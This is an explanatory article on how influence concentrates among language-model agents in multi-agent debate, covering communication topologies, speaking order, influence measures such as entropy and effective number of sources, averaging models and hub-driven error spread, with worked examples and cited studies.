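# Influence concentration in multi-agent debate

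## What a multi-agent debate is and what it means for one agent to dominate

In multi-agent debate, several language-model agents discuss a question to produce one answer. Each agent is a running copy of a model such as ChatGPT, with its own conversation history. The agents may be copies of the same model or of different models. Each first answers the question alone. They then read one another's messages, revise their answers over several rounds, and vote, usually by simple majority.

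Influence in a debate is concentrated when messages from a few agents change other agents' answers, or the group's final answer, far more than messages from the rest do. This matters because agreement looks like evidence. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Convinced Whom?* that three agents that agree after a debate may amount to three pieces of evidence, or to one decision that spread through the group.

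### Where the method came from

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, set out the form of debate that most later work follows. They wanted to fix two faults of the chatbots of the time, weak multi-step reasoning and invented facts stated with confidence. Each agent receives the full text of the other agents' answers, with an instruction to use them to update its own answer, and the step repeats. Most of their tests used three agents and two rounds.

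On arithmetic expressions built from six two-digit numbers, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among agents that didn't communicate got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On school mathematics problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, and the gap between voting and debate was about the size of the reported error. Du and colleagues also found debates in which every agent's first answer was wrong but the group still reached the right one, which a vote over the first answers could not have done.

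Later work found smaller gains from debate. Batra and colleagues compared debate with a vote that used the same amount of computation, and found that debate had an advantage of about one percentage point in two models and a smaller, inconclusive one in a third. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes two theoretical accounts that differ on whether debate helps. In the first, by Hu and colleagues, a hidden concept governs the agents' responses, and debate can beat the initial vote under certain conditions. In the second, by Choi and colleagues, each agent updates its belief by counting its neighbours' answers, and debate does not change the expected share of correct answers. This counting gives every neighbour's answer equal weight, an assumption that may not hold when influence is concentrated.

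The word "debate" also has an older use in AI safety. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) traces this use to a 2018 proposal for supervising AI systems, in which a judge follows an argument between models and tries to draw out hidden contradictions. The procedure described here has no judge, and the debaters settle the answer by voting.

### One debate, step by step

*PEAR* (Feng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete example with five agents. In PEAR, their version of debate, a program called the router chooses before each round which agents criticise which. The example adapts an accounting question from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. A company starts the year with $30,000 of inventory, buys $87,500 more, and has net sales of $102,000, of which 40% is gross profit. The task is to find the value of the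 inventory at the end of the year. The goods sold cost 60% of $102,000, or $61,200. The company had $117,500 of goods available, so $56,300 is left, which is option D.

| Agent | First answer | Confidence (1 to 5) | Receives critiques from | Answer after round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 3 | 3 and 4 | D |
| 2 | E | 3 | 3 and 5 | D |
| 3 | D | 4 | 1 and 2 | D |
| 4 | C | 3 | 2 and 3 | D |
| 5 | C | 2 | 1 and 3 | D |

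(The printed transcript first gives agent 4's letter as D, but the tally and the agent's own later revision both treat it as C.)

The five agents first answer independently, and each reports a confidence score. Three choose C, and the other two disagree with C and with each other. A vote at this point would pick C, but only agent 3 has the correct answer.

The agents then critique each other's answers. The agent that sends a critique is the source, and the agent that receives it is the target. The source reads the target's answer, reasoning and confidence, and looks for the first wrong step. Each agent receives two critiques, ten in all, and agent 3 writes four of them. The number of critiques an agent sends is called its out-degree, which is 4 for agent 3, 2 for agents 1 and 2, and 1 for agents 4 and 5. In its critique of agent 2, agent 3 explains that the formula needs no rescaling of the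 inventory. In its critique of agent 5, it clears up a confusion between a margin on sales and a markup on cost.

In the revision step, each target marks every critique as accepted or rejected and writes a new answer with a new confidence score. All four wrong agents switch to D, so all five agents now vote for D. Two more rounds follow, and no answer changes.

Agent 3 deserves most of the credit for the correction, but not all of it. Agents 1 and 4 had already calculated $56,300 but then picked the wrong letter. Agent 4 pointed out this mistake in agent 1's answer while making the same mistake itself. The example was chosen to illustrate the paper's method, so it doesn't show how often debates go this well.

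### Who writes to whom, and when

The fourth column of the table describes a communication graph, or topology, which shows which agents may send messages to which others in a given round. Four shapes recur in the literature. The counts below are for five agents, with two-way links in the star and one-way links in the chain and the ring, though implementations differ in link direction.

| Shape | Links | Messages per round | Out-degree |
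|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone to everyone (clique) | Every agent writes to every other | 20 | 4 for all |
| Star | One hub exchanges messages with each of the others, who never hear one another | 8 | 4 for the hub, 1 for the others |
| Chain | Each agent writes to the next in line | 4 | 1, except 0 for the last |
| Ring | A chain whose last agent writes to the first | 5 | 1 for all |

In the clique and the ring, no agent has a better position than any other. In the star, the hub, which has many more links than the rest, has four times the reach of any other agent, and it keeps that reach in every round if the graph stays fixed. Designers still have a practical reason to choose a graph other than the clique. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) reports that graphs with fewer links match or beat the clique while using much less compute.

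Timing is a separate choice from shape. When agents speak simultaneously, each one sees only what the others wrote in the previous round. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication in such systems, places the original procedure of Du and colleagues in this group. When agents speak sequentially, each one reads everything written so far, including messages from the current round. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, ran sequential debates with three agents and four rounds. Only the first of the twelve messages in such a debate is written without seeing another agent's answer. By the time the third agent speaks, the first two may already agree, perhaps only because the second read the first's answer.

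When agents speak simultaneously, their first answers show where each one stood before the discussion. But the agents may still have unequal influence, because a model reads the incoming messages in some order, and Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* that later answers carry more weight.

### What counts as concentration

An agent has influence in a debate to the extent that the other agents would have ended with different answers without its messages. In the accounting debate, some of the other four agents might have found their mistake on a second look, even without Agent 3's messages. For this reason, Batra and colleagues run a reflection control beside each debate, in which the same agents revise for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's messages. They count only the difference between the two runs as the effect of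 exchanging messages.

Concentration describes how this influence is divided among the agents, and researchers quantify it with measures such as influence entropy. The definition does not depend on whether the agents' answers are correct. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) studies populations of agents with no correct answer to find, so that, in its words, "What remains is influence alone." In ordinary debates, which do have correct answers, it is easy to mistake other things for concentration.

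An agent conforms when it changes its answer because others hold a different one, not because of their reasons. This can happen with or without one agent dominating. If four agents in a clique independently answer C and a fifth switches from D to C to match them, no single agent dominated, because the fifth would still have faced a majority of three without any one of them. But if the hub of a star answers C and the other four agents all switch from D to match it, the hub dominated, because the result would change without it. Wynn and colleagues observed something that looks like conformity: agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely as more of them did. This is a correlation, and an agent alone with its answer may also be facing a harder question. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) lists, among the marks of a good debate, that majority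 pressure should not automatically silence a minority.

In practice, a hub's influence can combine with conformity to the majority. Once a hub has persuaded two of the four other agents, the remaining two face a majority and may conform to it.

Agreeableness is a model's general readiness to give way, whoever is speaking. Du and colleagues noticed it in their agents, suspected that training on human feedback had caused it, and found that prompts for more stubbornness led to longer debates and better final answers. If two very agreeable agents speak simultaneously, one holding C and the other D, each adopts the other's answer, so neither dominates even though both gave way completely.

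Unequal agreeableness, however, does concentrate influence. Xu and colleagues grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one, had the stronger one speak last, and varied its agreeableness by prompt. On questions where the two sides initially disagreed and the debate ended on one side's answer, a less agreeable strong agent prevailed 9.55 percentage points more often than an unprompted one, and a more agreeable strong agent 11.07 points less often. The extreme case is what *Who Is the Influencer?* calls a committed agent, which never changes what it says in response to others. If its partners are easily swayed, such an agent can dominate without a hub position or a good argument.

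That leaves justified leadership, where the dominant agent is right, as in the accounting debate. The group was about to vote for C, which was wrong, but agent 3 wrote four of the ten critiques and all the others ended with its correct answer. Suppose instead that the graph is the same, but agent 3 makes the markup mistake with high confidence and its four targets start out correct. If they accept its critiques as readily as before, the pattern of influence is identical, but the result is wrong unanimity, where every agent ends with the same incorrect answer.

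Experiments show that a privileged position can help or hurt the group's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues got higher accuracy by listing the agents with correct answers last, where they have the most influence, than by listing them first. The work on sparse graphs found that performance improves when the stronger models occupy the better-connected places. But a stronger model is still sometimes wrong. Xu and colleagues compared making only the strong agent stubborn with also making the two weak agents compliant. Adding compliance raised the strong agent's share of won disagreements from 68.38% to 71.43% but lowered the group's accuracy from 68.08% to 67.23%. The drop is small, but it counts against simply giving the best agent the last word. The weaker agents evidently contributed something, since even without any personality prompts the group scored 66.43%, against 62.32% for the strong model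 alone.

### Two claims to test

Feng and colleagues claim that hubs, early speakers and other privileged agents exert disproportionate influence, and that these agents anchor the group on wrong conclusions when they are wrong. This is their motivation for PEAR, which includes a penalty on agents that have already persuaded many others.

A researcher can check whether a few agents dominate a debate by measuring shares of influence, without knowing any correct answers. Their dominance entrenches errors only if the group keeps or spreads mistakes that the same agents, on the same questions, would have corrected had influence been more even. Finding that a dominant agent and its group were both wrong isn't enough to show this, because the group might have voted for the same error without a dominant agent.

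Whether domination lowers a group's accuracy depends on how accurate its agents are. Suppose five agents answer a question with two options, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote is then right about 68% of the time. If everyone instead follows any one agent, the group is right 60% of the time, so domination lowers accuracy by eight points even though the dominant agent is usually right. But if the dominant agent is right 80% of the time and the others stay at 60%, the group is right 80% of the time when it follows that agent and only 75% when it takes an equal vote. On hard questions, where each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority vote is right only 32% of the time, so following any single agent is better.

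One agent's dominance can therefore hurt or help, depending on which agent leads and what the group would have done without a leader. Assuming that agents err independently also overstates the advantage of voting, because copies of one model tend to miss the same questions. When voting has less of an advantage, the group loses less by letting one agent lead.

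## Measuring how influence is shared among agents

Researchers measure influence by counting things a transcript records, such as accepted critiques, adopted answers and shared mistakes, because it doesn't show what the agents would have answered without one another's messages. A debate may look balanced on one of these counts and lopsided on another.

### Accepted critiques

The adoption rate is the share of an agent's critiques that their targets accept:

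adoption rate = critiques accepted ÷ critiques sent

An agent that criticises four targets and persuades three has a rate of 0.75 for that round. In PEAR, an agent that sends no critiques gets 0.

The adoption rate is an average per critique, so it does not reflect how many targets an agent reached. In a star network of five agents whose targets accept every critique, all five have an adoption rate of 1, although the hub persuaded four agents and each of the others persuaded only the hub.

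The rate also counts critiques that changed nothing. Feng and colleagues instruct targets to accept a critique only when its correction is sound, but many critiques contain no correction. In the second round of the accounting debate, all five agents already agreed on D, and the critiques mostly confirmed it. A target that accepts such a critique raises the source's rate without changing its answer.

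PEAR combines the rates from successive rounds into a running score, the agent's accumulated influence. The score starts at 0, and after each round the router updates it:

new score = 0.5 × old score + 0.5 × adoption rate

The weight of a round therefore halves with every round that follows. After five rounds, the number used in the experiments, the first round has one-sixteenth the weight of the last. In the accounting debate, every change of answer came in round 1, so in a five-round version the decisive round would barely affect the final scores.

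### Disagreements won

Xu and colleagues look at answers instead of accepted critiques. For each question they compare the answer the strong model gives alone, the answer the weak model gives alone, and the group's final answer. They keep only the questions on which the two models disagree and the group ends on one of their two answers, which is about 45% of the total. Influence is then a share of these questions:

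strong agent's influence = debates ending on its answer ÷ debates ending on either side's answer

The weak pair gets the remainder, so the two figures always sum to 100%.

Xu and colleagues drop debates that end on a third answer because they can't credit the outcome to either side. This can overstate the winner's influence. Suppose that of 100 disagreements, 40 end on the strong agent's answer, 30 on the weak agents' answer and 30 on something else. The strong agent scores 57% (40 out of 70), although its answer prevailed in only 40% of the disagreements. Discussion may also have had the most effect in the discarded debates, since the group settled on an answer neither side started with.

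A score of 50% doesn't mean equal influence, either. The strong agent faces two copies of the weak model, so it would lose every one of these disagreements in a vote on the starting answers and score 0%. The measure also counts the weak pair as one side, so it can't show whether one weak agent led the other.

### Influence entropy and the effective number of sources

To describe a whole group with one number, researchers first divide each agent's influence score by the group's total. This gives shares p₁ to pₙ that sum to 1. Influence entropy is then:

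influence entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ) ÷ log n

The measure is 1 when all agents have equal influence and 0 when one agent has all of it. Feng and colleagues calculate it from the accumulated influence scores after the last round.

In the accounting debate, the reported influence scores after round 1 are 0.34 for agent 3, 0.18 for agent 1 and 0.16 for each of the other three. With natural logarithms, the five entropy terms are 0.367, 0.309 and three times 0.293, which sum to 1.555. Dividing by log 5, or 1.609, gives an entropy of about 0.97. Agent 3 has about twice the influence of any other agent, yet the entropy is only 0.03 below 1, its value when all shares are equal. Entropy is highest at equal shares, and near that maximum even sizeable departures from equality change it very little.

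(The printed scores don't follow from the paper's own formula. Agents 4 and 5 sent one critique each, so after one round each could only score 0 or 0.5, and agent 3 could not have scored more than 0.5. They are best read as an illustration.)

A second summary is the effective number of sources, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number of sources = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

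The effective number of agents is one divided by the sum of their squared influence shares, so it equals k when k agents share influence equally. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. If the agents' estimates have independent errors of equal size, an average weighted by influence is as precise as a plain average of this effective number of estimates. Influence shares alone don't establish whether the errors are independent, so five copies of one model with equal influence count as five sources even if they all make the same mistakes.

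| How five agents share influence | Largest share | Influence entropy | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 each | 0.20 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.34, 0.18, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 for four agents, 0 for one | 0.25 | 0.86 | 4.0 |
| 0.50 for one agent, 0.125 for the others | 0.50 | 0.86 | 3.2 |
| 0.80 for one agent, 0.05 for the others | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1.5 |

The third and fourth rows have the same entropy, although one group has a powerless agent and the other has a dominant one. This matters when comparing graphs because the last agent in a chain sends no critiques, so a five-agent chain can't score above 0.86 even if the other four agents are equally persuasive. The effective number of sources distinguishes the two cases, but the largest share is easier to interpret than either measure and is worth reporting alongside them.

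Both summaries are also only as reliable as the scores they are computed from. In the star where targets accept every critique, shares based on adoption rates are all equal, which gives an entropy of 1 and five effective sources. If the researcher counts accepted critiques instead, the hub accounts for four of the eight, and the same debate matches the fourth row of the table.

### Shared errors

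Batra and colleagues measure something different, which is whether the agents are right and wrong on the same questions. They mark each of three agents as correct or incorrect on every question and estimate r, the correlation between the agents' correctness. The effective number of independent voters is:

effective number of independent voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2r)

The formula also comes from averaging. The average of three scores with correlation r has (1 + 2r) times the variance of an average of three independent scores, so it is as reliable as an average of 3/(1 + 2r) independent scores. The group therefore has three effective voters if r is 0, two if r is 0.25, and one if r is 1. It has more than three if r is negative, which means one agent tends to be right when another is wrong.

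Adoption rates, disagreements won, entropy and the effective number of sources all describe who is followed. The effective number of independent voters describes whether the agents fail together, whatever the reason. Three copies of a model that never communicate have no influence on one another, but they may still miss the same questions. Conversely, suppose each of three agents leads on a third of the questions and the other two always copy the leader. Averaged over all questions, every agent has an equal share of influence, yet the group amounts to a single voter. (Feng and colleagues avoid hiding this kind of rotating dominance by calculating entropy for each question before averaging.)

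The number of independent voters also has limitations. Calculating it requires many questions with known answers, so it can't describe a single debate. Differences in question difficulty raise r even when agents don't communicate, because they all tend to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Batra and colleagues address this by comparing debate with their reflection control and by repeating the analysis on questions where the agents initially disagreed. The measure also treats three different wrong answers the same as three identical ones, although only identical answers are wrong unanimity.

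None of these measures shows whether the leader was right. Agent 3's share of 0.34 in the accounting debate would be just as large if the agent had misled the others to the same extent. Likewise, if three agents always succeed or fail together, r is 1 whether they are right on 90% of the questions or on 10%.

### Whether a message caused the change

A target can say it accepts a critique without having changed its answer because of it. In PEAR's template, the target gives its new answer first, then its confidence and reasoning, and then its decision on each critique, so a model that follows this order has already committed to an answer when it writes "accept" or "reject".

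Batra and colleagues found that the written reasoning, too, often comes after the decision. They forced agents to answer right after reading the other agents' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among responses in which the agent changed its answer, the forced answer already matched the eventual one 65.4% of the time in Qwen3.5-9B, against 22.3% in the reflection control. The figures were 52.4% against 35.4% in Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% against 12.6% in Gemma-4-E4B. These agents didn't give verdicts on critiques, but if their reasoning often explains a choice they have already made, a verdict written alongside it may do the same.

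A better test is to change the messages and see whether the answer changes. Batra and colleagues gave agents four versions of the same incoming messages: complete, with only the final answers, with only the reasoning, and with the other agents' responses removed. They measured how strongly the agent preferred the other agent's answer to its own previous one. In the Qwen model, compared with no message, the answer alone multiplied the odds in favour of the other agent's answer by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone by about 3.7. Measured in log-odds, these two effects added up to roughly the effect of the complete message in Qwen, but to less than that in Llama and more in Gemma. A message's influence therefore can't always be divided cleanly between its answer and its reasoning.

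They also swapped authorship labels without changing the wording, so that an agent saw its own previous response labelled as another agent's and the other agent's response labelled as its own. The swap multiplied the odds in favour of the answer labelled as the agent's own by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model. Moving the agent's own response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. A message's influence therefore depends partly on who the reader thinks wrote it, which a count of accepted critiques can't show.

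Removing one message at a time can still miss influence. In the accounting debate, agents 3 and 4 both told agent 1 that its letter didn't match its calculation. If either critique would have been enough on its own, deleting just one changes nothing, and neither agent gets credit. A researcher would have to delete both to see that the advice mattered.

### Balanced influence and correct answers

A group at Virginia Tech tested whether debates with more evenly shared influence produce better answers. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, credit an agent each time another agent switches to the answer it gave in the previous round. They weight each switch by a score from 0 to 1 that a language-model judge gives to the switching agent's reasoning. They then turn the totals into shares and calculate influence asymmetry:

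influence asymmetry = 1 − influence entropy

Counting switches shows how many agents a source moved, which adoption rates leave out. But every agent that held the adopted answer gets credit for the switch. If a leader persuades one agent and a third agent then joins them, the leader and its first follower get equal credit for the third, which makes influence look more even than it was. The weighting also makes influence look more even when followers copy without giving reasons, because those switches add little to the leader's total.

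The measure responds to deliberate domination. When Pitre and colleagues prompted one agent to act as a dictator, the balance score (the inverse of asymmetry) fell by 83%. Five other kinds of disruption, such as agents ignoring one another or flipping between positions, lowered it by 5% to 42%.

On 100 MMLU-Pro questions, debates with more balanced influence tended to end in correct answers. The rank correlation between balance and correctness was 0.50 to 0.55 for GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14B, Gemini-1.5-Pro and a mixed group. Consensus among the agents correlated much more weakly with correctness, at 0.17 to 0.20. Pitre and colleagues also combined balanced influence with other measures of the discussion, such as how readily agents responded to one another. When the initial majority was wrong, debates with high combined scores ended in the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with 40% for debates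 with low scores.

These results don't show that balancing influence would improve accuracy, because a hard question could make agents both defer to whoever seems surest and get the answer wrong. Comparing only debates that began with a wrong majority reduces this problem, but the 74% and 40% figures reflect all the measures together, so they don't isolate balance. More balance also wasn't always better. Accuracy rose as the scores went from low to moderate, but several curves flattened or fell at high values, and Pitre and colleagues suggest that forced balance may be one reason.

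Pitre and colleagues also gave the agents different jobs, such as sceptic, evidence reader and verifier, so that each would have something to contribute. They chose this design because uneven influence can be desirable in ordinary question answering, where one agent may know the answer. The correlation may therefore be weaker, or reversed, in a debate like the accounting example.

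## Influence from an agent's place in the network or the speaking order

An agent can gain influence without being more persuasive if more agents read its messages or read them at a better moment. To isolate the effect of position, we can start with a model in which all agents are equally able and none gives reasons.

### Discussion as repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot described such a model in 1974. Each agent starts with a numerical opinion, such as an estimate of an inventory's value. In every round, it replaces its number with a weighted average of the numbers it can see, which may include its own. The weights an agent gives add up to 1 and never change.

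Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, used this model to ask when a large group reaches the truth. They start from a known result. If every agent can reach every other, directly or through intermediaries, and opinions don't go round in a cycle, all agents end with the same opinion. This shared opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and an agent's weight in it is its long-run influence:

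influence of agent j = sum, over every agent i, of (influence of i × weight that i gives to j)

An agent is therefore influential when influential agents trust it, and out-degree alone doesn't determine its influence. In one of Golub and Jackson's examples, agent 1 divides its attention equally between agents 2 and 3, agent 2 attends only to agent 1, and agent 3 attends only to agent 2. Agents 1 and 3 have one reader each, but agent 1's reader gives it full weight, while agent 3's reader gives it half. The long-run influence of agents 1, 2 and 3 is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, respectively.

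The condition about cycles matters in small groups because two agents that each adopt the other's opinion will swap opinions forever, as the two very agreeable agents do when they trade C for D. A star network behaves the same way if the hub attends only to the outer agents and they attend only to the hub. The cycle disappears once agents give some weight to their own opinions.

### A star of five agents

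Suppose that each outer agent in a star of five gives half its weight to its own opinion and half to the hub's, and that the hub weighs all five opinions equally, at 0.2 each. The hub's influence then has to satisfy:

hub's influence = 0.2 × hub's influence + 4 × 0.5 × an outer agent's influence

An outer agent's influence is therefore 0.4 times the hub's. The five agents' shares of influence sum to 1, so the hub has 0.38 and each outer agent has 0.15. In a clique where every agent weighs everyone equally, each has 0.20.

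Most of this happens within a few rounds. If the hub starts at 1 and the other agents start at 0, each later opinion equals the share of it that comes from the hub.

| After round | Hub's opinion | Each outer agent's opinion | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Long run | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

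If a group stops after one round and averages its opinions, the hub gets even more weight than its long-run share. The outer agents have already moved halfway to the hub's initial opinion, but they haven't yet responded to the hub's own move towards them.

The other shapes give different results. In the ring and the chain below, each agent gives half its weight to itself and half to the agent before it. The first agent in the chain has nobody before it, so it keeps its opinion.

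| Shape | Largest long-run influence | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Clique | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Ring | 0.20 | 5.0 |
| Star | 0.38 | 4.1 |
| Chain | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The chain is the most concentrated of the four, although its out-degrees are almost equal. The first agent receives no messages, so its opinion never changes and the others' opinions gradually move towards it. It accounts for half of the group's average opinion after three rounds and eventually has all the influence. A hub that never revised its opinion would too.

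### What the hub costs the group

Concentration of this kind changes how widely the group's answers scatter around their average, but not the group's average error. If all five agents tend to overestimate by 2%, the group overestimates by 2% on average whichever agent has the most influence, because the weights always sum to 1.

Suppose exactly one agent is wrong and its estimate is 10 too high. The clique ends up 2 too high. The star ends up 3.8 too high if the hub made the mistake and 1.5 too high if an outer agent did. If each agent is equally likely to be wrong, the average error over the five cases is 2 in both networks, but in one case out of five the star's error is nearly twice the clique's.

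When the agents' errors are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the group's estimate is σ² divided by the effective number of sources. This is 0.20σ² for the clique and 0.24σ² for the star, which is 21% more. The star's standard deviation, a measure of its typical error, is 10% larger. The gap shrinks when the agents' errors are positively correlated, because there is less independent information to lose. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two agents' errors, the star's variance is only about 4% higher than the clique's.

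A star can also give a more precise estimate than a clique if the best agent is at the hub. With the weights used here, this happens when the variance of the hub's error is below about 60% of the variance of the others' errors. This agrees with the sparse-graph finding that groups do better when stronger models are in better-connected positions.

### When a large group reaches the truth

Golub and Jackson assume that each agent's starting opinion equals the truth plus an independent error that averages zero, and that no agent starts out almost perfectly informed. They prove that, as the group grows, the shared opinion converges to the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks towards zero. Otherwise the errors don't fully cancel, because an agent that keeps a fixed share of the influence adds that share of its own error to the shared opinion, however large the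 group is.

A star network fails this test. With the same rules and n agents, the hub's influence is n ÷ (3n − 2), which is 0.38 for five agents and 0.34 for a hundred, and never falls below one third. The effective number of sources rises from 4.1 with five agents to 8.5 with a hundred but never reaches nine, so a star of a thousand agents is less precise than a plain average of nine independent agents.

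When links run both ways and each agent weighs its neighbours equally, an agent's influence is proportional to its number of links. Golub and Jackson show that in such networks, the only obstacle to the group reaching the truth is an agent that keeps a fixed share of all the links as the group grows. In other networks, the obstacle can be a small group that receives attention from everyone else, even if the attention is indirect and no single member stands out. Removing a hub therefore does not solve the problem if every agent still reads the same three summarisers.

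They also point out that how quickly a group agrees has nothing to do with whether it reaches the truth. In the star above, opinions nearly coincide after three rounds, but on an answer that gives the hub too much weight. Early agreement in a debate therefore doesn't show that the network has combined the agents' knowledge well.

Most debates have between three and ten agents, so a condition about ever larger groups does not apply to them directly. The effective number of sources is more useful at that size. The condition is still a reason for designers not to expect extra agents to dilute a hub's influence, since in a star network they mostly don't.

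### Where language-model agents depart from the model

Language-model agents usually choose between discrete answers, which cannot be averaged. Each agent either switches or stays, so small differences in position can have large effects. Suppose the hub of a star network answers D and the four outer agents answer C. If the hub follows the majority it reads and each outer agent defers to the hub, then in one simultaneous round the hub switches to C and the outer agents switch to D, so D goes from one vote to four.

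The model also fixes every weight in advance, whatever the message contains. Golub and Jackson acknowledge this rigidity and treat the model as a first approximation. Language-model agents can read each other's reasons, and in tests by Batra and colleagues, reasons influenced the Qwen model more than answers alone. An outer agent with a good argument may persuade the hub and, through it, the rest, while a hub with a weak argument may persuade nobody.

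Averaging adds no new information after the first round. The final opinion is a mixture of the starting ones, so if everyone starts out wrong, it can be right only if the errors cancel. Du and colleagues saw groups recover in some debates where all the first answers were wrong. The agents in those debates must have worked something out during the exchange or on a second attempt.

The condition that Golub and Jackson prove applies only to errors that agents don't share. If copies of one model all hold the same misconception, a very large group of them converges on it even if they all have equal influence.

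### Human groups with and without a centre

People who estimate quantities fit the model more closely, since they can move part of the way towards one another. Becker, Brackbill and Centola compared centralised and decentralised groups of people in an experiment published in 2017. According to *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, a study of how networks and culture evolve together, when groups made a collective estimate, decentralised groups became more accurate over time, whereas groups in which central individuals had a disproportionate effect were more likely to become less accurate.

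The result for centralised groups fits the averaging model, in which a hub pulls the group's average towards its own estimate and away from an initial average that was often closer to the truth. The improvement in decentralised groups does not fit the model, which leaves the group's average unchanged when all agents have equal influence. Accuracy may have improved because people with better estimates were slower to give them up, which would have given them more influence than their position did.

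Other experiments with people have given conflicting results on whether discussion helps. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that some studies found substantial benefits for group and individual estimates, while others found systematic bias, herding and groupthink. Its title indicates that the distribution of first estimates explains part of the difference. This is plausible for centralised groups in particular. If most people underestimate a quantity, a central person with a higher estimate pulls the group towards the truth, but the same person would do harm in a group whose average was already right.

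### Errors that start at the hub

The most direct measurements of hubs in language-model systems come from Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*. They studied six software frameworks in which agents with different jobs, such as manager, worker and reviewer, divide up a task. To compare networks, they introduced the same small error at a chosen agent and counted how many agents came to rely on it. The error was a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. They did not count agents that mentioned the notice only to reject it.

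In the two frameworks with a star network, the result depended heavily on where the error started.

| Framework | Spread when the error starts at the hub | Spread when it starts at an outer agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

An error that starts at an outer agent can reach the others only if the hub accepts it, and the hub usually stopped it. An error at the hub reaches every agent at once. In LangGraph, most agents had adopted the error by the second message step, while in chains it advanced one agent at a time.

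These differences between hub and outer agents are much larger than the averaging model predicts, where the hub has 2.5 times the influence of an outer agent. But the figures may not carry over to debate, because the hub in these systems is a manager or supervisor with authority over the workers. The workers also had no view of their own about the data source before the notice arrived, whereas agents in a debate first work out their own answers and can compare them with the hub's. Finally, the adoption measure is all or nothing, so a claim that everyone accepts counts as 100% even if nobody has thought much about it.

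The same experiments show that removing the hub doesn't by itself contain an error. Xie and colleagues also tested two frameworks in which agents broadcast to one another without a central agent, and the error spread through both within three message steps. In five of the six frameworks tested, it eventually reached every agent, even in some that included a reviewer or a quality-assurance role. An evenly connected network keeps a group from depending on one agent's mistakes, but any agent's mistake can spread quickly to the whole group if agents accept whatever they read.

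Feng and colleagues examined a separate question, the accuracy of debates on fixed graphs, by running a star, a chain and a ring alongside PEAR.

### Answers that come later in the list

Position matters even in a clique, because a model reads the answers in some order. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simultaneous debates with ten agents and one round of discussion. Before the agents read the first answers, the researchers arranged those answers with the correct ones last, with the correct ones first, in a fixed order, or in a random order.

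A random order did about as well as a fixed one, but placing the correct answers last raised accuracy. The table shows some of the gains over ordinary debate, in percentage points, on two reasoning tests and one mathematics test.

| Model | Logical deduction | Geometric shapes | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.8 | 22.8 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 13.6 | 24.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0 |

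For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, whether debate helped depended on the order. On logical deduction, it scored 42.0% alone and 41.2% after an ordinary debate, but 64.0% when the correct answers came last. Stronger models gained less, partly because they had less room to improve. Qwen-plus gained nothing on logical deduction, where it already scored 94.0%.

Placing correct answers first groups them together just as placing them last does, but it gave lower accuracy. The gain from placing them last therefore depends on their position and can't be explained by grouping alone.

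These gains measure how sensitive a debate is to order, and they are not available in practice, since a designer who knew which answers were correct would not need a debate. (Zhang and colleagues also propose an ordering method that uses agreement between agents in place of the answer key.)

A second experiment separated the effect of position from that of correctness. For each of three questions, Zhang and colleagues collected 40 correct and 40 incorrect responses from a Qwen model. They listed all the responses from one side, then gradually added responses from the other side after them, repeating the debate at each step. The outcome tended to favour whichever side came later, whether or not it was right. About 20 later responses were enough to shift the outcome by 50% against 40 earlier ones. Even with the same 80 responses present, the result depended on which side came first.

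Three questions are too few to estimate how large this effect usually is. They do show that order alone can change the outcome, because nothing else differed between the two arrangements of the full list.

### The advantage of speaking first

In sequential debate, the advantage is reversed. Xu and colleagues had a stronger model debate two copies of a weaker one, and compared debates in which the stronger model spoke first with debates in which it spoke last. They tested ten pairs of models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, for a total of 40 comparisons.

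Of the disagreements that ended on one side's answer, the strong agent won 79.84% when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. The group's accuracy was 68.78% with the strong agent first and 66.43% with it last, and the order had the same effect on all four sets of questions. Accuracy changed much less than influence because the two models agreed on many questions and the weaker model was sometimes right when they disagreed.

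A large advantage in ability partly makes up for speaking late. For each additional percentage point in the accuracy gap between the two models, the strong agent's influence when it spoke last rose by 0.9 points, and the benefit of speaking first shrank by about 0.4 points. A gap ten points wider than average would therefore reduce that benefit from 21 points to about 17. The effect of speaking order on accuracy showed no such pattern.

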